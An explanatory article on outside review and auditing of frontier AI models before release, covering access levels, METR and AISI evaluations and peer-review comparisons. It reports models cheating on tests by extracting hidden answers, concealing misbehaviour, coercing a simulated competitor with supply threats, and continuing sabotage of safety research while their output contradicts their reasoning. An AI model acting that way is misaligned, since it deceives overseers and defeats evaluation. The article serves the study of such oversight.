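# Expert Review of AI Models Before Release and Its Relation to Regulation

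## What is an outside review of an AI model before release?

An outside review is an assessment of an AI model, or of the evidence about it, by people who do not work for the company that trained it. The reviewers come from non-profit laboratories, universities, specialist firms and government institutes. They mainly examine whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and whether it would deceive the people who oversee it. Much of this work resembles the refereeing of scientific papers, but the comparison does not hold for the decision about whether to release the model.

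### The model and the decision to release it

These reviews concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) reserves the term for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety, such as guiding a non-expert through the design of a biological weapon. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art, regardless of danger. The later definition is easier to apply because nobody can tell what a new model could do before testing it. As a stand-in for dangerous abilities, the 2023 paper suggests starting with models that took some very large amount of computation to train. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI),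 a government body that tests models by agreement with developers, has used a similar stand-in, though its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* acknowledges that this could miss other risky systems.

A developer builds such a model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous body of writing. In post-training, the developer trains it on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards outputs which score well. The developer saves versions of the model during this process, called checkpoints, which can differ a great deal. The Chinese company DeepSeek published scores for successive checkpoints of its R1 model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) reports that one intermediate checkpoint scored 59.0% on a mathematics contest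 for high-school students, while the final model scored 79.8%. An outsider who tested only the intermediate checkpoint would have described a much weaker model than the one the public received.

Between the end of training and release, the developer runs evaluations, which are planned tests of what the model can do or how it behaves. It also has people deliberately search for harmful behaviour, which is called red teaming, and adds safeguards such as filters on what users ask and what the model answers. It usually reports the results in a document called a system card. The developer normally decides for itself whether and how to release the model. Anderljung and colleagues describe a range of options from unrestricted release to no release, with release under added safeguards in between. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards later, but once it publishes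 the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it cannot take them back.

### Three kinds of review

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sorts the company's outside reviews into three kinds, which work well enough for other developers' reviews too.

In an independent evaluation, outsiders run their own tests. Before the release of GPT-5, outside teams examined how long the model could work unaided, whether it would scheme against its overseers, how well it could plan laboratory work and how much it could help a hacker. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, and gave the biology and cybersecurity testers versions with and without safeguards. The version without safeguards matters because a model that refuses to explain a procedure may still be capable of doing so. Several teams could also read the model's written reasoning, which they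 checked for signs of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance by a model that detects a test.

In a methodology review, the developer runs the tests and outside reviewers check its methods and evidence. OpenAI chose this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish. A malicious user might retrain the model to help with biological or cyber attacks, so OpenAI tried such retraining itself to estimate the worst case. Few organizations outside the large laboratories could have repeated the experiment, so the reviewers spent several weeks examining test records and details of the retraining and recommending changes. OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

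The closest AI equivalent of a referee's report is also a methodology review. METR (2026), a US non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report arguing that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage. METR read an unredacted version dated 11 February and commented on whether the information was adequate, how rigorous the analysis was and where it disagreed. It then reviewed a revised version dated 3 March. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", though it found several supporting claims weak without further analysis. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a reviewer working before release does not have.

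In the remaining kind of review, subject specialists probe the model. For GPT-5 and an earlier product, ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited a panel of biology experts to try scenarios they had devised themselves on a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, however harmful. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They could tell a useful instruction for a particular laboratory step from a fluent summary that would leave a beginner stuck, which is easy to miss when testing with a fixed set of questions. But their scores are expert opinion, and another panel with other scenarios might score the same model differently.

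Organizations use different terms for this work. OpenAI reserves "red teaming" for attacks on particular safeguards and treats specialist probing as a separate activity. AISI uses "expert red teaming" for both specialists' probing of a model's abilities and their attacks on its safeguards. A system card's description of the outsiders' work is therefore more informative than the developer's label for it.

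An audit is broader than a review. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Such an audit covers the whole company, including its information security and the models it uses only internally. Neither an audit nor a review currently certifies that a system is safe. AISI judges that the science is too young for outside evaluators to give that assurance with confidence.

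### How the process compares with journal peer review

A scientific journal takes a paper through five steps, and each has some counterpart in AI practice.

| Step | At a journal | For a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Authors send in a manuscript on finished work | The developer hands over a checkpoint, test results or a risk report |
| Editor | An editor with no part in the work screens the paper and chooses referees | The developer chooses and invites the reviewers |
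| Referees | A few specialists, usually unpaid, read the paper and write reports | Reviewers test the model or read the evidence, under a confidentiality agreement and often for pay |
| Revision | Authors amend the paper and answer the referees point by point | The developer may add safeguards, repeat tests or rewrite its report |
| Decision | The editor accepts or rejects the paper | The developer releases the model or holds it back |

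An outside tester of an AI model has one advantage over a journal referee. The tester can put new questions to the model itself, while a referee rarely repeats an experiment and mostly has to take the reported data as given.

One problem with outside reviews is that the developer chooses the reviewer. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that share non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Excerpts that OpenAI has published from its own contracts require testers to get its written approval before publishing, and they treat the outputs of an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information even if the tester produced them. OpenAI says that it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that no payment depends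 on a test's result. Even if that is so, an author who submits to a journal has no comparable control over the referees.

A journal's referees, like the outside reviewers of an AI model, can only make recommendations. The journal's editor, who has no stake in the paper, decides whether to reject it after weighing the referees' reports against the authors' reply. AI practice has no such third party. In the gpt-oss review, outside reviewers made recommendations and OpenAI, which had developed the model, decided which to accept. Anyone can read OpenAI's reasons for the recommendations it turned down, but nobody was in a position to overrule them.

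The two processes also have different purposes. Referees judge whether a paper's claims are new and well supported, while a review before release has to help decide whether people should have the model at all. A paper that accurately describes a dangerous model can deserve publication even if the model should not be released.

### The one literal case: DeepSeek-R1 in *Nature*

DeepSeek's R1, a well-known model for mathematics, coding and similar reasoning tasks, has gone through ordinary journal peer review. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, it is thought to be the first major language model to do so. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 with an unrefereed paper, and *Nature* published the refereed version on 17 September. By then, users had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, a site where developers share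 models. The referees could improve the paper but had no influence on the release.

The referees did improve the paper. In response to their comments, DeepSeek toned down language that made the model sound human and clarified technical details, including the kinds of training data and the model's safety. The referees also took up the question of whether DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as researchers at OpenAI suspected, according to press reports in January. DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models, but acknowledged that the training data for its base model included AI-generated text from the web. The DeepSeek-AI team's supplement to the paper (2025) adds that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek did not publish the training data. Lewis Tunstall,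 a referee who works at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure of the denial but found it plausible because other laboratories had got good results with DeepSeek's method. His confidence on the most disputed point thus came largely from replication, which was possible because the method and the model were already public.

The supplement reports safety tests on six public benchmarks and on DeepSeek's own questions, including tests in several languages and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Guo and colleagues conclude that R1 is moderately safe on its own, comparable to a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with the filtering system on DeepSeek's own service. That system is separate from the model, so people who download the weights do not get it. *Nature* was right to publish this finding, but a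 regulator would then have had to consider whether moderate safety was enough.

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who also refereed the paper, approves of the exercise. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, he says that DeepSeek "basically showed its hand", which lets others verify and improve its methods. But he is not persuaded by all of the paper's claims. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, R1's experimental forerunner, for correct final answers, so the training also reinforced any dead ends in the text before those answers. He sees little reason to read that text as a record of how the model solves a problem. The published paper nonetheless keeps a passage about the model's "aha moment". *Nature* published an editorial to mark the paper's publication, titled *Bring us your LLMs*.

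### From invited testers to hired auditors

Outside testing of frontier models before release is a few years old. OpenAI says it first supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints with GPT-4, in 2023. The same year, Anderljung and colleagues proposed scrutiny by external experts as one of the minimum safety standards for frontier developers, and discussed licensing as a way to enforce such standards.

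Governments then set up testing bodies. The British institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, has been building its team since November 2023. Within about a year, it had reported tests of four language models from major companies, carried out several pre-release tests, and signed a memorandum with its US counterpart under which the two began joint testing. The US body, now the Commerce Department's centre for AI testing, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Under these arrangements, public employees joined the reviewers, but the companies still made the release decisions.

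In 2026 attention moved from single models to the companies that develop them. In January, Brundage and colleagues argued for auditing and set out a scale of four levels of assurance. They place the best current practice on the lowest level, where reviewers rely heavily on what the company tells them, and regard the top two as not yet feasible. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment that METR carried out in those months with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment examined the risk from AI agents used inside those companies, so it covered a period of time and was not tied to the launch of any one model.

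On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for what a rigorous audit involves. Six companies nonetheless signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and each has promised to hire an external auditor by 31 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish, so a model could be on the market long before anyone reads their findings.

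## How is an outside review carried out?

Most of the steps in METR's review of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026, are documented. Other reviews from the same year show the remaining steps.

### Agreeing the question and the terms

The reviewer and the developer first agree on which danger the review will cover. For Opus 5.5 it was the automation of AI research, since a model that could do much of a laboratory's work might lead to more dangerous models before anyone could prepare for them. METR (2026) asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR did not assess the model's alignment (how well its aims and behaviour match what its developer intends) or try to verify that Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies.

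Such a narrow scope is sensible for a small team with little time, but readers can easily overlook it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among the external evaluators that tested the model before release. A customer might assume that METR had looked at biological weapons or deception, but it assessed neither.

The two sides then sign terms. METR reviewed Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no compensation for such work, though companies give it access and tokens, the units of text developers use to measure model usage. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or by covering the cost of running the model, though some decline. METR also evaluates some models without the developer's involvement, as it did with DeepSeek-R1. This lets it avoid the developer's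 confidentiality terms, but it has to wait until the model is public.

### Receiving the model and drawing out its ability

Anthropic gave METR access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days through an API, an interface for sending text to a model on the developer's servers and receiving its replies. The developer may also give a reviewer information. For Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from earlier that month, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed an Anthropic employee. METR relied mainly on this material and on what it knew of earlier models, and supplemented it with its own tests. Much of an independent evaluation can therefore consist of weighing the developer's evidence.

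The reviewer has to record which version it tested. METR (2026) dates its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September, almost seven weeks before publication, and identifies the snapshot as the one a later METR report calls "Model 3 Early". For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, which, judging by its name, lacked the usual guardrails. METR could also read that model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026).

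The tester then tries to draw out the model's full ability, a step called elicitation. For a long task, the tester connects the model to a harness, which is software that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. The tester also caps how much text the model may process. A clumsy harness or a low cap makes a capable model look weak, so OpenAI sent METR a guide to setting up the harness for Codex, its coding product. METR believes that the wording of instructions can also change how often a model cheats on a task.

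### Running the tests and finding a yardstick

METR gave Opus 5.5 five tasks. One was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

Testers can run out of sufficiently hard tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability, but could not establish one. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. It also misread some nuanced instructions and, on a more open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. The tests alone could not support that conclusion, so METR also relied on the trend from earlier models and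 a little extra evidence from Anthropic.

Reviewers also need something to compare a score with, often human performance. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which eWeek (2026), in an article on METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, explains as the estimated time humans would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes. METR gets the human times partly from paid contractors. Most of the tasks behind its original calculation took them eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR has had to add longer ones.

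Cheating can make a time horizon estimate unreliable, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, well beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding them gave 71 hours but left several long tasks with no data, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours.

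METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous abilities. It based this judgment on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied.

The other common yardstick is a threshold of this kind, which the developer usually writes. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic uses CB-1, which concerns help with making known weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which participants worked on difficult scientific scenarios with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. Yet no report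 had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees, but complains that nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have changed the decision. The complaint is fair, because a reviewer cannot check a result against a cutoff that the developer has not set.

### Drafting, checking and release

METR drafted the summary of its Opus 5.5 review for the system card. Anthropic could review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final text. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its post. METR says that both sides informally understood this as a check for confidential information, and that the check did not lead METR to change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information,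 so METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

The developer then decides on release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and the company applies the same expanded biological safeguards to it as to two earlier models. On AI research, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and added that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". That consistency is weak support, since METR had stated that it was not trying to verify Anthropic's thresholds.

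These steps fit what OpenAI calls an independent evaluation, in which outsiders choose their own methods. OpenAI's examples for GPT-5 include METR's time horizon and the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. OpenAI also showed testers some of its own results so they could see where the model had improved.

OpenAI's other two forms of assessment differ in the middle steps of the process. In a methodology review, like the one for gpt-oss, reviewers can establish whether the developer's measurement is sound, but they do not make a second measurement. In specialist probing, like the biologists' work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the specialists answer structured surveys, and OpenAI weighs their answers alongside its other evidence.

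### What each level of access lets a reviewer conclude

"API access" can mean very different things, so reviews are hard to compare. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes describing access under three headings: the model, information about it, and time.

Reviewers can have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to the model. A black-box tester sends prompts and reads the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Testers can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so if they find no problems, they may simply have missed the prompts that would reveal them.

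Grey-box access gives the tester partial access to the model's inner workings. The tester might see the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, and so estimate how likely a rare answer is without generating thousands of replies. Fine-tuning, further training on the tester's own data, can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed. With white-box access, the tester can read and alter activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, and can use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. This gives the best chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on different behaviour.

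The developer gives the reviewer information about the model's training data, the set-up in which it will run, the developer's internal tests, and its safeguards. The developer can disclose a little or a lot about each of these. For internal tests, it might only attest that its results do not contradict the reviewer's, as OpenAI once did for METR, or it might hand over complete reports and transcripts. A reviewer could use those to work out whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test.

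Charnock and colleagues combine the three headings into access levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | What a reviewer can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts, replies and reasoning; several checkpoints; versions without safety training; filters on or off | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | Whether there are obvious dangers or weaknesses |
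| AL2 | Grey-box: token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning, filter responses | Tool configurations and sampling settings; how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days | A more reliable estimate of what the model can do, and of how safeguards hold up under targeted attack |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients, custom training objectives, the filters themselves | Contents of the datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | The most accurate estimate of the upper limit, and whether the developer's reported results stand up |

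They suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for large jumps in capability, and AL3 where the release decision depends on the result. The levels are also their interpretation of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The 20 days come from that code.

METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, which is below the lowest level for time. A company can offer more under one heading than another, but this does not make up well for offering less elsewhere. A full description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor that only white-box methods can find, and a reviewer who has only a week cannot read a thousand pages of test reports.

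Deeper access creates risks for the developer. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design, and a reviewer who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. Charnock and colleagues think that confidentiality agreements and controlled interfaces can manage most of these risks, and that AL2 is "clearly within reach". Their evidence is reasonably good, because developers have already granted many parts of AL2 separately, including fine-tuning and token probabilities. AL3 is more speculative. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted white-box access to a closed model, but they worked from public information, and companies may have given more access in private.

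### From one model to a whole company

Even full access to a model would leave some questions open. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly. It found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI could catch these habits, it would probably catch worse ones. But a later model that seemed better behaved might only have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

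Brundage and colleagues make a more general case for auditing the company. An auditor can be right about the thing examined and wrong about the company's risk, which they call an abstraction error. They describe four ways this can happen:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor clears the flagship product while a riskier internal model, with broader permissions, goes unexamined.
- **Configuration drift.** The developer adds a tool or relaxes a filter after the test, and the same model becomes more dangerous.
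- **Unsafe combinations.** A model refuses harmful requests in a chat window but carries them out when software chains many small steps together.
- **Boundary mismatch.** The public product is well defended while the servers that store the weights are not, and a thief who takes the weights can run the model without any of its safeguards.

An audit of the company also covers its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. An auditor might compare the computing power a company owns with the training runs it has declared, read the records of a release decision, and interview staff about whether they follow the written procedure. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) express how much confidence the findings deserve, while Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe only what the developer hands over.

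| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor works with | Example of a conclusion | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | API access to versions of one system, some internal documents, key staff | Three weeks of tests found no sign of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; practice that departs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
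| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems, decision records, interviews across departments | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | The company has run no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring or hardware; collusion between several parties |
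| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion techniques that nobody has foreseen |

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that their cost figures are loose guesses. The biggest practical change comes at AAL-2, where the auditor starts to rely mainly on direct evidence, including a check that the tested model is the one the public uses. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

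METR's work on Anthropic shows the difference. Its review of Mythos 5.2, which used API access and some company information, found the model substantially more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR directs readers to a separate assessment, which used much more internal information, for a broader view of how far AI had automated research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz, that assessment estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. A tester with only API access could not have produced that estimate, because it depends on how Anthropic's staff use the models.

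### A worked example: AISI and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* examines how far the model could get in a cyberattack if someone directed it to attack and gave it network access.

One of the two kinds of task AISI used was the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag". AISI sorts these challenges into four grades, from technical non-expert to expert, and averages its results over five runs. It capped runs at 2.5 million tokens on the two easier grades and 50 million on the two harder ones. On expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

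Each challenge tests one skill, but a real intruder has to combine many. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. The model had ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

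Mythos Preview did not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents a network that controls industrial equipment. AISI cautions that this failure is weak evidence of the model's skill with industrial systems, because the model got stuck in the office part of the network.

AISI concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has a way in. AISI cannot say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The simulations had no defenders fighting back and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm, so in those respects they were easier than a real attack. But the spending cap limited the model's results. Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that a larger budget would have improved it further.

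The small number of attempts also adds uncertainty. If the ten attempts were independent, three successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The 20 hours is an estimate by the people who built the network, whereas METR's baseline is based on contractors' times. AISI does not say on what terms it had access to the model or how long it had for the work, so a reader cannot place the evaluation on Charnock and colleagues' scale.

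AISI later tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which kept the same name and was not launched as a new model. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence of a real improvement, because no model had solved that simulation before.

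## What have outside reviews found, and did they change releases?

After an outside review, a developer may change the model or its safeguards, change only what it publishes about them, or make no public change. In the best-documented reviews of 2025 and 2026, developers mostly corrected their reports. Anthropic held back one model, Claude Mythos Preview, but cites its own tests as the reason.

| Review | Access and time | Visible effect | Source for the effect |
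|---|---|---|---|
| METR on Anthropic's sabotage report for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, internal documents, answers from staff; ten weeks | Anthropic revised its report | METR |
| METR on Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research | Report, survey questions, non-public supplement; seven weeks | METR expected a correction to the report | METR |
| Cybersecurity testers on Claude Mythos Preview | Early version; time not stated | Anthropic restricted the release, citing its own tests | Anthropic |
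| Biology experts on Claude Mythos Preview | Direct use of the model; 16 hours per person in the trials | None | Anthropic |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Final and "railfree" versions, raw reasoning | None | No effect to report |
| Outside assessors on gpt-oss | Test records, details of the retraining; several weeks | OpenAI changed its test method | OpenAI |

### METR as referee

Anthropic publishes risk reports, long documents in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed several of them. The first was a pilot report about sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. METR read unredacted drafts and an internal critique by Anthropic's own staff, and asked the company further questions in writing and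 on calls.

METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that Anthropic had not trained the models to make their written reasoning look harmless. A model rewarded for innocent-looking text might scheme without showing it in its reasoning. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the reasoning was negligible. It investigated further only because METR asked for details, and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of its report. A reader of the published report could not have caught this error.

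An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. One remaining issue was that Opus 4 might recognize a test without reasoning about it in writing, which would make its good behaviour in tests weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed. METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, partly because the model's abilities were limited. The two models did not change. The review may have influenced later models, since METR had recommended putting less pressure on models' reasoning and found it promising that Anthropic suggested steps in that direction.

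METR was more critical in 2026. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, because it could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) largely critiques that survey.

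The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and at 45% would both have chosen it, so even 16 such answers could not show that the risk was very low. Five people at first answered differently. After following up with them, Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of them had never directly answered the question. METR also thought the survey's wording, which presented it as a way to rule a danger level in or out, might have nudged staff towards reassuring answers.

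METR also found a gap in the argument. Evidence that a model cannot fully automate research does not show that it cannot dangerously speed research up. Progress could accelerate enormously if AI ran every experiment and analysed every result, even if people still chose the direction of research.

METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It ultimately agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of science during months of public use.

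A journal referee with these objections would probably have asked for major revisions. METR began its review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and shared the finished review on 27 April. It expected the main change to be an acknowledgement that one respondent had not answered. Rewording the report could not fix the survey's design. In May, METR (2026) published one review of the original text and another that allowed for the expected changes, and recommended that readers use the first.

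Opus 4.6 remained available to the public throughout this time, although the reviewers objected to Anthropic's safety argument. The model had been released before they objected, and METR was not asking Anthropic to withdraw it. In its March review of the sabotage report for the same model, METR had also noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

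By November, METR and Anthropic differed over whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review almost four months after 15 July, too late to affect any decision made that month. Outsiders have little evidence to settle the question. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day as the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

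### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour internal check of its alignment. In Anthropic's tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turned many of them into working attacks, with very little human guidance. On CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce 1,507 known flaws in real software, it succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. Although its safety policy did not require the restriction, Anthropic decided to give the model only to a limited group of partners, who would use it to secure important software in a programme called Project Glasswing.

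Several outside groups tested the model, mostly in earlier versions, before Anthropic announced it on 7 April. A group that Anthropic does not name tested an early version on simulated networks. This was probably AISI, because the results match those AISI published. The group also placed the model in a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) that was properly configured and up to date, and the model found no new way to break out. METR tested an early version for a limited period in March. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*.

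Anthropic says it considered the outside results in its overall risk assessment, but it attributes the restriction to its own findings about hacking. The outside results may have strengthened the case for the restriction, but there is no public evidence that they were decisive, and Anthropic is the only source on its reasons.

Andon Labs, which tests models by having them run simulated businesses, had an earlier version of Mythos Preview compete with two older Claude models at selling from vending machines. Mythos Preview got a competitor to depend on it for stock, then threatened to cut off the supply to dictate the competitor's prices. Neither of the older models did anything similar. Based on other internal tests, Anthropic expected the final version to behave at least modestly better, but it had not been able to give Andon Labs that version to test and said it regretted this.

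Another unnamed group tested whether Mythos Preview would sabotage AI safety research. It never did so unprompted. But when the testers placed it in the middle of a task where sabotage had already begun, an early version actively continued in 12% of cases and a later version in 7%, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its output did not match its written reasoning, which suggests concealment, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic said it was disappointed but considered this a fairly narrow weakness, and it went ahead with the limited release. The findings were available before partners received the model, but they had no visible effect on the decision.

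Others doubted the claims about hacking. In June the research group Epoch AI, which had tested the model before release, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Anthropic had claimed a leap in both finding software flaws and exploiting them, which the review treats separately.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index to measure exploitation. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap between the two models is uncertain. But Anthropic's results on real software also showed a large improvement, and Epoch AI considers the jump in exploitation clear.

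The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data between computers, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

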